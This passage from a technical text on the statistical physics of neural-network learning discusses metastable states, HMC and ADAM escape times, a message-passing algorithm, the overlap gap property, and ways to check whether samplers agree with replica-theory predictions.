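Physicists call such a trap metastable. A sampler can settle there and appear to be in equilibrium, although it will eventually leave. We can find both states by iterating the saddle-point equations from different starting values. Zero overlap leads to the unaligned, or universal, solution, and an overlap near 1 leads to the aligned one. Similarly, a sampler can start from random weights or from the teacher's weights.

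### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from a random start

Barbier and colleagues ran HMC from random weights for two networks with one hidden layer, k = d/2 and Δ = 0.1. One had a ReLU activation, four possible readout values and α₂ = 3. The other had a tanh(2x) activation, equal readouts and α₂ = 2.5. In both, the error fell quickly to the value that the universal solution predicts and plateaued there before drifting down towards the aligned solution. The plateau became much longer as d increased. The same plateau appeared when the teacher's weights were binary but the student's prior was Gaussian.

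They measured the escape time with the activation He₂/√2 + He₃/6 and α₂ = 1, counting HMC iterations until the quadratic overlap R₂ with the teacher clearly exceeded its universal value. For equal readouts, the universal value is 0.883 and the aligned value is 0.941, and they used thresholds between 0.903 and 0.909. R₂ is a safer measure than the test error because they estimate the Bayesian error as half the error of a single sample, which is justified only when the sampler has settled.

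They then fitted the escape times at different d with an exponential, exp(ad + b), and with a power law, adᵇ. The table gives the χ² of each fit, which measures its mismatch with the data relative to the error bars, so smaller is better. The ranges cover three thresholds for each experiment. The table also includes the equivalent results for ADAM, a popular variant of gradient descent.

| Algorithm | Readout weights | χ², exponential | χ², power law |
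|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | All equal | 1.1–2.2 | 6.4–8.0 |
| HMC | Random signs | 1.7–2.1 | 7.7–8.6 |
| HMC | Gaussian | 0.3–0.7 | 0.4–0.6 |
| ADAM | All equal | 5.6–21 | 27–61 |
| ADAM | Random signs | 4.5–13 | 12–17 |
| ADAM | Gaussian | 0.8–3.0 | 0.6–2.3 |

For equal readouts and random signs, the exponential fits better at every threshold. The experiment used α₂ = 1, far above the predicted transitions for HMC at 0.26 and 0.30, so a shortage of data cannot explain the slow escape. The growth with d rather than d² is consistent with neurons crossing the barrier one at a time or in small groups. But these fits cover a limited range of sizes and do not prove that every algorithm needs exponential time.

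For Gaussian readouts the experiments are inconclusive, because both curves fit about equally well and which one fits better depends on the threshold. The problem may be easier in this case, because neurons with large readout weights need little data to align. The learning curves are also smoother, without the long plateaus of the discrete cases. Barbier and colleagues say that larger experiments are needed to settle the question.

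### What ADAM finds

ADAM minimizes the training error rather than sampling the posterior, yet it stalls in much the same state. Barbier and colleagues trained networks with k = d/2, α₂ = 5, almost no label noise (Δ = 10⁻⁴) and a teacher with equal readouts. With ReLU, the error stayed at twice the universal value for a long time. We would expect this factor of two from a single posterior sample in the metastable state, rather than an average over many samples.

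With tanh(2x), however, ADAM stalled close to the universal error itself. Barbier and colleagues attribute the difference to tanh having no quadratic part. An unaligned tanh network can learn only the linear part of the target, and for a linear problem an optimiser such as ridge regression can match the Bayesian average.

The escape times in the table come from ReLU networks with the readouts fixed at the teacher's values and the best batch size for each d. For equal readouts, the universal error was 0.0122 and the optimal error about 0.00001, so a trapped network's error was about 1,000 times the optimal error. The predicted transition was at α₂ = 0.22, so ADAM used more than 20 times the amount of data at which the aligned state is predicted to dominate. When ADAM also trained the readouts, escape took at least ten times as many updates. Adding weight decay gave qualitatively similar results.

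A wider student can remove the factor of two. In the matched setting, the variance between samples equals the Bayesian error, and averaging s independent samples divides that variance by s, so the excess error is (1 + 1/s) times that of the full Bayesian average. In an experiment with d = 200 and a teacher with 100 neurons, a 500-neuron student trained with ADAM reached about the error expected for s = 5, which is 1.2 times the universal error. Barbier and colleagues suggest that the wide student in effect combines five networks of the teacher's size. The student still did not reach the aligned state.

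With two hidden layers, HMC and ADAM get stuck in different states. For a tanh network with equal readouts and α₂ = 4, HMC reached a state in which the first layer had aligned and the second had not. This state matches a solution of the replica equations with an excess error of 0.2. HMC began to move on to full alignment only at d = 50. As d increased, ADAM stopped at the universal error without aligning either layer, and the reason is unknown.

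### A message-passing algorithm without the aligned state

Barbier and colleagues also tested an algorithm that cannot align neurons by design. Maillard and colleagues developed it for quadratic networks under the name GAMP-RIE, which stands for generalised approximate message passing with a rotationally invariant estimator. The version for general activations works as follows:

1. It estimates the linear part of the target with a formula similar to ridge regression and subtracts it from the labels.
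2. It treats everything beyond the quadratic part as extra Gaussian noise of variance g(1), the total variance of the cubic and higher terms.
3. What remains is, for each example, a noisy linear measurement of the matrix S that determines the quadratic part. The algorithm repeatedly estimates S from these measurements and cleans the estimate by adjusting its eigenvalues.

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d. In the limit of large d, its fixed-point equations are the same as those of the universal solution, so its error follows that solution for any amount of data, provided the solution is unique, as it was in all the tests. Simulations with d = 150 and d = 200 confirmed this. A fast algorithm can therefore reach the error that the universal solution predicts, even where that solution does not describe the dominant part of the posterior.

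For binary weights, some samplers do even worse. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects them, gets stuck in a glassy state that does not correspond to any solution of the replica-symmetric equations. In tests with d = 150 and ReLU or the similar ELU activation, the sampler's error from a random start was above the universal error in part of the range, while GAMP-RIE still matched the prediction. Barbier and colleagues leave open whether GAMP-RIE is the best polynomial-time algorithm in this regime.

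### Typical solutions and the ones algorithms find

In the experiments so far, the replica equations usually predicted the trap that kept algorithms from reaching the state the free energy describes. For random labels, the free energy can be less closely related to how algorithms behave. Annesi and colleagues used full replica symmetry breaking to calculate the exact capacity of the negative-margin perceptron, which may misclassify each example by up to a set amount, and compared it with the performance of gradient descent.

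They also looked for an overlap gap, a range of overlaps that never occurs between two typical solutions. If there is no gap, a specially designed message-passing algorithm provably finds solutions up to capacity. Gradient descent, however, stopped short of capacity whether or not there was a gap. Gradient descent can therefore fail even when the free energy shows that solutions exist and its overlap distribution guarantees that some efficient algorithm finds them.

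Annesi and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is biased towards highly atypical solutions. The free energy weights every solution equally, so solutions in rare regions hardly affect it, even if those regions are the easiest to find. They think gradient descent fails when it can no longer reach these regions, and that a calculation of typical overlaps cannot detect this.

The perceptron with binary weights shows the opposite mismatch. Algorithms find solutions in rare, dense regions, even though typical solutions are isolated from one another at any number of examples per weight. Researchers think that finding solutions becomes hard only at about 0.77 examples per weight, shortly before the capacity of 0.83. They conjecture that above 0.77, no two solutions, typical or atypical, have an overlap within a certain range. This stronger condition, called the overlap gap property, rules out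 a broad class of algorithms whose output changes little when the data change slightly.

### Does raising the temperature help?

When isolated solutions trap a sampler, allowing some training errors might connect those solutions. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* shows that, for binary perceptrons, whether this works depends on how the likelihood penalizes errors. If every misclassified example receives the same penalty, as with a fixed probability of flipped labels, the posterior stays frozen at every finite temperature.

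In a perceptron with 10,000 binary weights, flipping one weight changes the neuron's input by 0.02 on every example. If the perceptron classifies 5,000 examples correctly, the flip typically makes it misclassify a few dozen of them. The number of new errors grows like the square root of the number of weights, so at any fixed temperature, flipping a single weight becomes very unlikely in a large perceptron.

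A smoother penalty can remove the freezing. Suppose the penalty for an example at distance u on the wrong side of the boundary is u^c. The paper's criterion predicts freezing for c below ½ but not above ½, except at zero temperature. Squared error in regression is also smooth, but the criterion is specific to binary perceptrons, and nobody has derived an equivalent for wide networks.

Learning is still possible when the posterior is frozen, because an algorithm need not sample from it. The paper finds that dense regions of weights persist beyond the zero-temperature threshold of the overlap gap property if some training errors are allowed, and extend further as the permitted error grows. When a teacher generated the labels, a message-passing algorithm found such regions and predicted well, even where recovering the teacher or fitting every label was computationally hard.

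### How to read a disagreement with the theory

A sampler can test the replica predictions for errors and overlaps, including those for metastable states. It is less suited to finding a discontinuous transition, because a run can stay in the state where it started. One can also estimate ln Z by multiplying the energy by β and integrating the average energy from β = 0, the prior, to β = 1, the posterior, but the sampler must reach equilibrium at every β. In the cubic case, a run that never aligned would underestimate ln Z by about 0.252 per example.

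The most informative check is to run the sampler from both random weights and the teacher's weights. Several random starts are not enough, because the chains can all end in the same metastable state and agree with each other. Another check is the Nishimori identity, by which the mean squared difference between the outputs of two independent chains in equilibrium equals that between one chain and the teacher. Barbier and colleagues tested this for a ReLU network with d = 150 and α₂ = 5. The identity held both for chains that started at the teacher and for chains stuck in the universal state. It failed in the glassy state of the binary networks. A failure in a matched model therefore shows that sampling is unfinished, but a success does not prove equilibrium.

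| Result of long runs in the matched setting | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The two starts disagree, and each matches a different solution of the replica equations | Unfinished sampling, in a trap that the theory predicts |
| The random start matches no solution, and the Nishimori identity fails | Unfinished sampling, possibly in a glassy state |
| The two starts agree, and their difference from the theory shrinks as d grows at fixed ratios | Finite size |
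| The two starts agree, and their difference from the theory persists as d grows | An error in the theory |

The last two cases are hard to tell apart because a larger d reduces finite-size effects but can make sampling exponentially slower. Barbier and colleagues had this problem in HMC runs with the activation He₂/√2 + He₃/6. After the runs escaped the plateau, R₂ settled about 1% away from the predicted value, and they could not tell whether the cause was finite size or an effect missing from the theory.

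With real data, there is no teacher from which to start a run. A network trained by another method can provide a second starting point, but both runs may still miss the dominant state. A flat error curve is weak evidence of equilibrium, because the error of Baglioni and colleagues' deep ReLU networks sometimes stayed flat for millions of steps before dropping.
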